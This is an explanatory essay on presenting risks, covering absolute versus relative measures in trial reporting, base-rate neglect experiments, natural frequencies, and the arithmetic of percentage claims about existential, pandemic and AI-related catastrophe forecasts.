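The *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists 30 items as the minimum for a trial report, and these include giving both an absolute and a relative measure. The 2010 version only "recommended" this, and *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 extension of that version, still uses the same wording.

More than 190 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2006, including the six that Schwartz and colleagues examined, yet 12% of the trials in those six did not report the absolute risks anywhere. CONSORT depends on journals to enforce it, and Schwartz and colleagues want editors to reject any paper whose abstract does not give the absolute risks next to the ratio, as in "10% v 15%; relative risk 0.67". The audits all cover trials from before the 2025 version of CONSORT, so its firmer wording may still have some effect.

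Systematic reviews are better at reporting baseline risks because many follow a fixed layout. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, has a summary-of-findings table that shows the risk without treatment, the risk with it and the relative effect side by side for each outcome. Cochrane reviews use these tables, and *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* is the plan for a trial to find out which layout their readers understand best. These rules don't apply to newspapers, advertisements or government websites, where most people read about risks.

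### Can absolute figures mislead too?

An absolute figure can make a worthwhile treatment look pointless. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of death over five years from 4% to 3% in fairly healthy people. Most doctors would consider this important, but many patients might dismiss a 1-point reduction as trivial. If a million such people took the drug, it would prevent 10,000 deaths.

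In two studies, people were more willing to accept a drug when they heard only its relative benefit. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports a survey in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a drug. When told that the drug would halve her risk of dying of heart disease within ten years, 68% said yes. When told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did, although this also halves the risk, from 2% to 1%. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study of people with high blood pressure, who rarely refused treatment after hearing its relative benefit. But 23% refused after hearing the absolute reduction, 32% after hearing the number needed to treat, and 56% after hearing their own probability of benefiting.

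The patients who refused were not necessarily wrong. Saving the 10,000 lives would require a million people to buy and swallow the tablets. Multiplying by a million increases the benefits and the burdens equally, so if the drug isn't worth taking for any one of these people, it isn't worth giving to all of them. The population total is a good argument only if it includes something that the individual's calculation leaves out. For example, a vaccine also protects other people, and a government that persuades bakers to use less salt can lower everyone's risk with almost no burden on each person.

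Totals can mislead as badly as percentages. Brown and de Barra quote an NHS page's claim that breast screening saves about 1,300 lives a year in the UK. A woman cannot tell from this total how likely screening is to save her, because it omits the number of women screened, just as a relative risk omits the baseline.

Giving absolute instead of relative figures does not remove the influence of wording on people's judgements. In the Geneva survey, 68% of doctors called the drug effective when they read that it lowered mortality by 2 points, but only 52% did when they read that it raised survival by 2 points.

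Schwartz and colleagues would rather show people the absolute risks with and without many different treatments than go back to "a 25% reduction", which hides the baseline. People would then learn that a fall from 4% to 3% is large for a drug given to fairly healthy people. In Geneva, the doctors and patients who saw mortality, survival and the relative reduction together judged the drug most accurately.

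## Base-rate neglect and how it differs from a missing baseline

A reader who sees only "50% lower" lacks the baseline rate needed to work out the absolute risk. In base-rate neglect, also called the base-rate fallacy, people know the base rate but give it too little weight when judging a particular case. The base rate is how common a condition is in a group before anyone considers evidence about that case. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments*, defines the fallacy as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual, when people ought to combine the two.

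### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky reported the classic experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

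Nobody can say exactly how likely Jack is to be an engineer, because that depends on how many engineers and lawyers fit his description. But both groups read the same description, so only the base rates should make their answers differ. The odds of drawing an engineer are 70 to 30 in the high group and 30 to 70 in the low group, so they are 5.4 times as high in the high group. If people in the low group give a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, people in the high group should give him an 84% chance. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% in the low group and 55% in the high group.

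The participants understood the base rate. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to contain no clue about his job, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by how closely a description resembles a stereotype, which they call representativeness, and the number of engineers in the sample does not affect how closely Jack resembles one.

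People can also neglect a base rate that they know without being told. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and unsociable student with flashes of sci-fi imagination. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. A separate group had guessed that about 20% of graduate students were in humanities or education and 7% in computer science, so the odds before reading the sketch were about 3 to 1 against computer science. The psychology students did not think the sketch was strong evidence. They expected first guesses based on that kind of personality test to be correct only 23% of the time.

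### The taxicab problem

Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems has a correct answer, whereas in the engineer-lawyer study only the gap between the two groups has a correct value. In the version in Bar-Hillel (1977), an earlier report also titled *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time, for cabs of either colour. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

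Bayes' theorem gives the answer. In its odds form, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85. Multiplying by 4 gives 60 to 85, which is a probability of 60 / 145, or 41%, so the cab was probably Blue despite the witness's report. The table shows the same calculation for two other cities and, for later comparison, the base rate multiplied by 4.

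| Green cabs in the city | Old odds | New odds | Chance that the cab was Green | Base rate × 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 60 to 85 | 41% | 60% |
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 200 to 50 | 80% | 200% |

The witness is equally accurate in all three cities, but the chance that the witness is right ranges from 4% to 80%. A likelihood ratio of 4 therefore cannot determine a probability by itself, just as a relative risk of 1.5 cannot determine the risk of lung scarring. Both are multipliers that need a starting value. A relative risk of 4 at least rules out any baseline above 25%, but a likelihood ratio of 4 is compatible with any base rate because odds have no upper limit.

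The median and most common answer was 80% among 147 people in three studies that Bar-Hillel cites. In her own test, 36% of participants answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. She spells out the tempting argument, which applies the witness's average accuracy over all cabs to this one identification. But the witness's "Green" identifications are wrong more often than right. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Green and mistakenly call 17 Blue ones Green.

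The 1% row is relevant to preventive detention. Bar-Hillel cites legal writers who pointed out that violence is rare, so a person detained as potentially dangerous is probably harmless. If 1% of a group would become violent and an expert were as reliable as the witness, a court that followed the expert would detain about 25 harmless people for each dangerous one.

### A base rate ignored and a base rate never given

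The 80% answer is correct only in the last row, where Green and Blue cabs are equally common. Anyone who gives it is in effect using a base rate of 50%. People can reach this answer by ignoring the 15% after reading it or by not noticing that they have no base rate, which are different mistakes.

A person can neglect a base rate only if they have it, either because the problem states it or because they already know it roughly, as the students judging Tom W. did. With a missing baseline, nobody has stated the rate, and the reader overlooks the gap or fills it with an unstated guess. Bar-Hillel mentions an experiment of this second kind, in which Hammerton (1973) left the base rates out of a similar problem and his participants showed no sign of noticing. They could not have solved it with Bayes' theorem unless someone supplied the rate. Supplying the rate would have let a careful participant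 solve the problem, but it does not help someone who reads "15%" and still answers 80%.

A person who takes "cuts the risk by 50%" to mean that 50 people in every 100 benefit has in effect assumed a baseline of 100%, perhaps without realizing it. Someone who guesses a baseline of 10% and multiplies correctly avoids this mistake, though their answer may still be badly wrong if the guess is far off.

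### Why a likelihood ratio is not a relative risk

A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, while a relative risk multiplies probabilities. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret tests. HealthKnowledge's *What is a likelihood ratio?* defines the ratio for a positive result as the test's sensitivity divided by 1 minus its specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

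The two multipliers give almost the same result for rare conditions, as the 1% row shows, but not for common ones. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a bacterial throat infection, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics when the chance is above 50%. A quick test with a likelihood ratio of 2 comes back positive. The odds rise from 30:70 to 60:70, so the chance is now 46% and the doctor should not prescribe. A doctor who treated the 2 as a relative risk would double 30% to 60% and prescribe. The opposite mistake is to double the odds when an exposure doubles a 30% risk, which gives 46% instead of the correct 60%.

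Base-rate neglect and a missing baseline are easy to confuse because the same number can be both a relative risk and a likelihood ratio. If we know that someone has had an outcome and want to know whether they were exposed, the relative risk is the likelihood ratio, with the outcome as the evidence. In the earlier population of 10,000, a quarter are exposed and the relative risk is 2. The odds of exposure are 1 to 3 in the whole population and 2 to 3 among the cases, so 40 of every 100 cases were exposed. We need the baseline risk to predict the outcome from the exposure, but to infer the exposure from the outcome we need the share of people exposed instead.

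Bar-Hillel tested this backward inference with a problem about suicide among people aged 25 to 35. The rate was three times as high among single people as among married people, and 80% of the age group were married. Participants had to estimate how many of every 100 people who died by suicide were single. The ratio of single to married people among the deaths is 20 × 3 to 80, or 60 to 80, so about 43 of every 100 were single. The median answer was 75, given by 16 of the 37 participants, which would be correct if the age group had equal numbers of single and married people.

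This result is clearer evidence of neglect than the cab problem. People who answer 80% about the cab may only be repeating a number from the question, but 75 appears nowhere in the suicide problem, so participants must have turned "three times" into odds of 3 to 1 and stopped there. In some variations, Bar-Hillel left out the share of married people or asked participants to estimate it. They knew that most people of that age were married, yet 75 remained the most common answer. A base rate can therefore be both missing and neglected, since a reader may estimate it well and still not use it.

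### Do relative measures encourage a base-rate error?

Sprenger and Stegenga also argue, separately from their argument about expected utility, that relative measures cause people to overestimate treatments through a mistake they call the reference class fallacy. People who hear that a drug cut cardiac events by 34% think that 34% of all patients benefit, when the figure refers only to the patients who would otherwise have had an event. This mistake is different from the reference-class problem of choosing which group's rate to look up.

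The 34% comes from the Helsinki Heart Study of the drug gemfibrozil, in which five years of treatment lowered the risk of cardiac disease from 4.1% to 2.7%. Bobbio and colleagues presented this result to physicians as if it came from two drugs, one that cut the risk by 34% and another that cut it by 1.4 percentage points. The physicians were much more likely to prescribe the first.

Sprenger and Stegenga raise the objection that the physicians did not have the baseline, so they could not have known that the figures described the same drug. They accept this objection, and it is decisive for this experiment. A drug that cuts a risk by 34% is better than one that cuts it by 1.4 points whenever the baseline is above 1.4 / 0.34, or 4.1%. A physician who pictured patients with a 10% risk was right to prefer drug A for them. Because the physicians had no base rate to neglect, the experiment shows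 what people do when a baseline is missing, not base-rate neglect.

As an example of a real fallacy, Sprenger and Stegenga cite Malenka and colleagues (1993), who did give the baseline. Patients imagined a 50% risk of dying within a year and a medicine that cut this risk by 50%. Only 28.2% correctly said that treating 100 people would prevent 25 deaths, while 47.7% said 50. These people had the baseline but misused it. The result is hard to interpret, though, because 50 is both the percentage reduction and the number of people out of 100 who would die without treatment. Some participants may have used the baseline and forgotten the reduction.

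The Brazilian dentists' answers of 25 and 50 patients in 100 are clearer, because with a baseline of 4% they can only have come from ignoring the baseline. This supports Sprenger and Stegenga's claim that people make the mistake even with full information. It gives less support to their claim that relative measures are to blame, since the dentists who read plain counts did almost as badly.

The mistake is also only loosely related to base-rate neglect as Kahneman and Tversky studied it. Their participants had two pieces of information that suggested different answers, and gave nearly all the weight to one. Malenka's patients and the dentists had no evidence about an individual to distract them. They had to calculate a percentage of a percentage, and many used the wrong total. Sprenger and Stegenga's argument best supports printing the risks with and without treatment, which supplies the baseline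 and makes the multiplication unnecessary.

### How general is the neglect?

*The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* recounts that by 1980 Bar-Hillel considered the existence and generality of the base-rate fallacy settled. Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had "oversold" it. His literature review found that people almost always use base rates, though how much depends on the task. For example, they rely on base rates more when they have learned them implicitly.

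Both sides can cite the engineer-lawyer study. The groups' averages of 50% and 55% differ by more than chance would explain, so people did not ignore the base rate, but the difference is far smaller than Bayes' theorem requires. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, agrees that conclusions from the literature depend on which hypothesis researchers set out to reject, and argues that they should stop testing whether people are perfect Bayesians. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary on his review, calls it persuasive but overstated and defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard. For someone interpreting a test result, the size of the error matters more than whether the base rate had any effect, and in these studies the error is large.

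Bar-Hillel explains some of the variation by arguing that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. In one earlier study of the cab problem, half the participants chose the statement that only the witness mattered, though they could have chosen the correct statement that both the witness and the base rate mattered. She then changed the cover story. In one version, a machine has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a test that is right four times in five points to the other. The numbers match the cab problem, but the base rate now seems to describe the motors themselves, and the median answer was 40%. In another version, the witness is replaced by a pedestrian who heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. This evidence is no more specific to the cab involved than the base rate is, and the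 median was 48%. The effect was not reliable, however. Across all seven problems of these kinds, the median was 60% and the most common answer was still 80%.

Participants may also have doubted that Jack's description was drawn at random, and the mix of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers is a guide to his job only if it was. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, reran the problem to test whether this matters. According to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, neglect falls considerably when people watch the random draw or do it themselves. The 41% answer to the cab problem also depends on an assumption, that the cab in the accident was like a random draw from the city's cabs. This would be wrong if Green drivers were more reckless or Blue cabs rarely worked in that district. Bar-Hillel accepts that a known local rate should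 replace the citywide one.

Gigerenzer went further in 1991, arguing that most of the supposed errors, including base-rate neglect, do not violate probability theory. If probabilities are frequencies over many cases, a single cab has no probability of being Green, so no answer about it can be wrong. This is a respectable view of probability, but it does not help a court that has to decide. If the court heard many such cases and believed the witness each time, it would blame the wrong company in 59% of them.

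Later work makes the average answer look less informative. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that nearly all the evidence came from problems with very low base rates and accurate tests. They tried a wider range and still found neglect, but the average described hardly any of their participants, because one group ignored the base rate almost entirely and the other took almost full account of it.

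Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, accepted a plan by Chan and Feldman to repeat seven of Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 studies with 800 people online. One reviewer worried that such participants are too experienced. Half of his own sample from the same recruitment website had already taken part in more than 1,700 studies, so many may have seen problems like these before.

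### Natural frequencies

The cab calculation is easier with counts. Of 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of them Green. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls Green are Green, or 41%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) with showing that people solve these problems much more often when the percentages are replaced with natural frequencies.

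Their best-known example is breast screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance, or 7.8%, of having cancer. Most physicians in an early study put it at 70% to 80%. Ignoring the base rate but doing the rest correctly would give 89%, so many of them had probably made a different mistake. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* calls this mistake the inverse fallacy. It means confusing the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. Both mistakes give 80% in the cab problem, so that answer doesn't show which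 one a person made.

Natural frequencies make both mistakes harder. They also prevent a missing baseline, because the first step is to count how many people in the whole group have the condition. Counts taken from separate groups can still omit the base rate. For example, "8 in 10 women with cancer test positive, against 96 in 1,000 without it" doesn't show how common cancer is. Converting "50% higher risk" into natural frequencies also requires the baseline.

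Researchers disagree about how much natural frequencies help. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that 16 of 24 physicians solved a screening problem given in natural frequencies, compared with 1 of 24 who got it in percentages. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* Its published version found a smaller effect, with success rates of 24% for natural frequencies and 4% for probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who fail translate the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports even lower success rates with natural frequencies, between 14% and 17% in three studies, and concludes that researchers have often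 overestimated the benefit for the general population.

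## Percentage claims about catastrophes with little or no track record

Natural frequencies begin with a count of the people who had the outcome, and nobody can make that count for human extinction. Other catastrophes, such as a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, are too rare for past cases to give a reliable rate. The baseline risk of such an event has to come from judgement, and judgements differ widely.

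In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) lists three high estimates of existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the median forecasts from a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
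|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees, astronomer, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation | 50% |
| Participants at an Oxford conference, 2008 (median) | Human extinction | 19% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Human extinction | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Human extinction | 1% |

(An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's chance of a good future.)

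Some of the spread arises because the rows measure different outcomes, since a civilisation can collapse without everybody dying. But three of the rows are about extinction, and they range from 1% to 19%. A project that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would lower it by 0.1 percentage points on the lowest of these estimates and by 1.9 points on the highest. The choice of experts matters too. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* warns that the tournament's organisers recruited some of its experts because they study catastrophes, and people who choose that subject probably think the risks are high.

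AI models also give different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In September 2026 their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark two months earlier, but that benchmark scores forecasts against known outcomes, which don't exist for an event that has never happened.

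On the dashboard, each model's forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 also rose by a factor of 1.42 when the model assumed faster AI progress than it had predicted. The median forecast was 0.47%, so a 42% increase adds only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Relative and absolute cuts in extinction risk

A percentage cut in extinction risk can be relative or absolute. In Thorstad's notation, a relative cut of $f$ reduces a risk $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and an absolute cut reduces it to $r - f$. The two are easy to mix up, even when explaining them. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's series of blog posts based on the paper, gives "from 20% to 18%" as an example of both kinds of 10% cut, but an absolute cut would leave 10%.

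The distinction matters for a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2013 paper he imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives, because

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

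Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks the description is misleading. The cut must be absolute, for one thing. A relative cut of the same size, starting from a risk of 1%, would save a hundredth as many lives. The cut must also apply to the cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in the whole billion years. If the risk in each century is $r_P$ and there are $N$ centuries, the cumulative risk is

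$$r_C = 1 - (1 - r_P)^N$$

For people to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, a constant risk per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, slightly lower than necessary.) Someone who puts the present risk at 20% a century would have to divide it by more than 100,000 and keep it that low. Bostrom's sentence makes this enormous task look easy by using a tiny absolute figure, which is the reverse of the problem with medicines, where a relative figure can make a small benefit look large.

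Thorstad's objection depends on the risk being the same in every century. If all the danger were in this century, an absolute cut of 10⁻⁸ now would be worth about 100 million lives. To value the cut, we also need to know the risk $r$ in each later century. People who survive this century can expect $1/r$ centuries in all, counting this one, with a billion lives in each.

| Risk in each later century | Average number of centuries, if people survive this one | Lives gained by an absolute cut of 10⁻⁸ now |
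|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| None | 10 million | 100 million |

Bostrom's 100 million is the last row. A reader who expects the danger to stay at 20% a century should replace it with 50.

### A model in which the baseline cancels out

So far a percentage cut has been worth more when the baseline is higher. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that this can fail for extinction, using a model that he takes from Ord. Three assumptions define it:

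- Every century of human existence has the same value, $v$.
- Every century has the same risk of catastrophe, $r$.
- Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

The chance that people are still here after $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$. Adding up the value of all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

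At a risk of 20% the future is worth 4 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and changes nothing later. The chance of surviving this century rises by $f \times r$. Survival is worth $v/r$, the value of this century and all the later ones that people can expect. The gain is therefore

$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

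and the baseline has cancelled out. The table shows what happens when somebody halves the risk.

| Risk per century | Risk this century after halving | Fall in risk | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 5$v$ | 0.5$v$ |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50$v$ | 0.5$v$ |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 500$v$ | 0.5$v$ |

In Thorstad's model, when the risk is a tenth as high, halving it prevents a tenth as much risk, but the future that people would have lost is ten times as long, so halving the risk is worth the same. A patient deciding about a statin needs the risk difference, because preventing a death is worth the same to them whatever the baseline. In Thorstad's model, the risk difference isn't enough without the baseline. An absolute cut of 1 point is worth $0.01v/r$, which is 0.05$v$ at a baseline of 20% and 0.5$v$ at 2%.

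Thorstad concludes that, in the model, a higher risk of extinction adds nothing to the value of a relative cut in risk and lowers the value of an absolute one, although people who think extinction is likely often argue that this makes preventing it more urgent. Thorstad also concludes that, since $f$ cannot exceed 1, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value that Bostrom's argument suggests.

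The cancellation happens because one symbol stands for two different baselines. Write $r_0$ for the risk in this century and $r_L$ for the risk in each later one. The gain becomes

$$f v \times \frac{r_0}{r_L}$$

and the fraction equals 1 only if the two risks are the same. If the risk is 20% now and 0.1% in every later century, the gain is 200 times as large as in the original model.

Thorstad tries several changes to the other assumptions. The table shows the gain from a 10% relative cut.

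| Change to the model | Gain | At $r$ = 20% | At $r$ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $fv$ | 0.1$v$ | 0.1$v$ |
| The $n$th century is worth $n$ times as much | $fv/r$ | 0.5$v$ | 50$v$ |
| The $n$th century is worth $n^2$ times as much | $fv(2-r)/r^2$ | 4.5$v$ | 49,950$v$ |
| The cut applies to every century | $\dfrac{f}{1-f} \times \dfrac{v}{r}$ | 0.56$v$ | 56$v$ |

The baseline appears again in the formula in each of the last three rows, and the gain is smaller for a pessimist than for an optimist.

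The baseline also matters when the percentage applies to only one cause of extinction. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. One of their models gave $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculated the cost twice, keeping the 1% relative cut. If the risk from all causes is 20% a century, many of the people saved from a biological catastrophe soon die out from another cause, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

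### Will the risk stay the same?

Most replies to Thorstad dispute his assumption that the risk is constant. Many people who worry about extinction believe in what he calls the time of perils, after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. They think the risk is high now because people have acquired dangerous technology but not yet learned to control it, and that it will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad's formula for this case shows how much the result depends on the length of the dangerous period. The risk is set at 20% a century during that period and 0.1% a century afterwards.

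| Length of the dangerous period | Gain from cutting this century's risk by $f$ |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200$fv$ |
| 10 centuries | 28$fv$ |
| 20 centuries | 3.9$fv$ |
| 50 centuries | 1.0$fv$ |

After 50 such centuries, hardly anybody would be left to enjoy the safety, so the original model is almost exactly right. Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period would restore a very large value but, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he finds the arguments for expecting one unconvincing.

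Readers discussed the question online in *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One argued that a larger population is harder to wipe out, and that people will spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad replied that this isn't enough, because humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. He said that anyone who expects this should give a model of why it would happen.

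Another reader pointed out that the risk must have been low for most of human history, or nobody would be here. Anyone who thinks it is high now already believes in one large change, so a later return to low risk should not seem much stranger than permanent danger. A third reader replied that the risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, or drift, and the second reader conceded that leaving out those possibilities had been a large mistake. In a comment on a related model, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reader makes the opposite complaint, that even a low constant risk is an extreme assumption. At a constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³.

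Someone unsure which view is right might see a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% a century after this one. The value of surviving this century is then 0.9 × 5$v$ + 0.1 × 1,000$v$, or 104.5$v$, and a relative cut of $f$ in this century's risk is worth about 21$fv$. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls. If that chance were 0.1% instead, the cut would be worth only 1.2$fv$. The baseline therefore cancels out only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will never fall, and no track record exists to justify either that certainty or the 10% estimate.

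### "Five times more likely"

A percentage increase in epidemic risk also can't give an absolute risk without the baseline, which does not cancel out here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when the researchers asked for the chance if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test. The Institute says only that the generalist forecasters' results were similar.

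Perrigo (2025) reported in *Time* magazine's *In the Loop* that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The ratio is correct, and the annual risk rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 12 more such epidemics in every 1,000 years if the risk stayed at that level. A reader who knows only the ratio can't work out this rise, and can conclude only that the original risk was no higher than 20%.

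"Than they were just a year ago" goes further than the forecasts, which compared two possible states of the world in the same year. The wording has a basis, because the researchers' test showed that an OpenAI model had already matched the virologists, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. But when the Institute ran another survey after that result, the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, since different people answered and the outcome was a little broader, but it is a reason not to treat the fivefold increase as something that had already happened.

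The 1.2 points are not negligible either. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 3% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher one. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario where AI helped many untrained people, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies added safeguards and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

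In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the narrower risk of an epidemic caused by one person or a very small group. Such attacks are too rare to count, so he multiplies judgements about separate stages, including how many people have the ability, how many would try, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic. He estimates a baseline of 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if AI passes certain thresholds and nobody takes precautions. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

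Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, while in his estimates AI multiplies the risk by about 7. Multiplying both ends of the baseline range by 7 gives 0.14% to 9.8%, not far from his actual range of 0.15% to 13% for the risk with AI. So most of the uncertainty about the risk with AI comes from uncertainty about the risk without it, and knowing the multiplier exactly would hardly narrow the range.

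The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its heading gives a "roughly 5x increase" in the probability if AI progress is rapid instead of slow. The report also gives the median expert's absolute figures, so readers can check the increase against them.

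| Forecast | Lower risk | Higher risk | Ratio | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, per year (Institute, 2025) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year (Righetti) | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 | 0.85 points |
| The same (Righetti's reviewers) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 points |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 (Institute, 2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
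| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The "5x" applies to the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The forecast for 2030 increases more than twelvefold, but by fewer percentage points than either of the other two.

### A multiplier on one step

Laboratory trials can measure some of the stages that lead to a catastrophe, and the result is often a multiplier. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines 77 people's predictions about one such trial. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to use AI models as well. In the internet-only group, 6.6% finished the core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI, a difference that chance could explain.

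The respondents had expected AI to help. Their median forecasts were 12% without it and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%. All of them had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

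The researchers then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, five times the 5% who succeeded without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. When respondents imagined that half the novices with AI succeeded, ten times the rate without it, the median forecast rose to 1.3%, about four times the original 0.3%.

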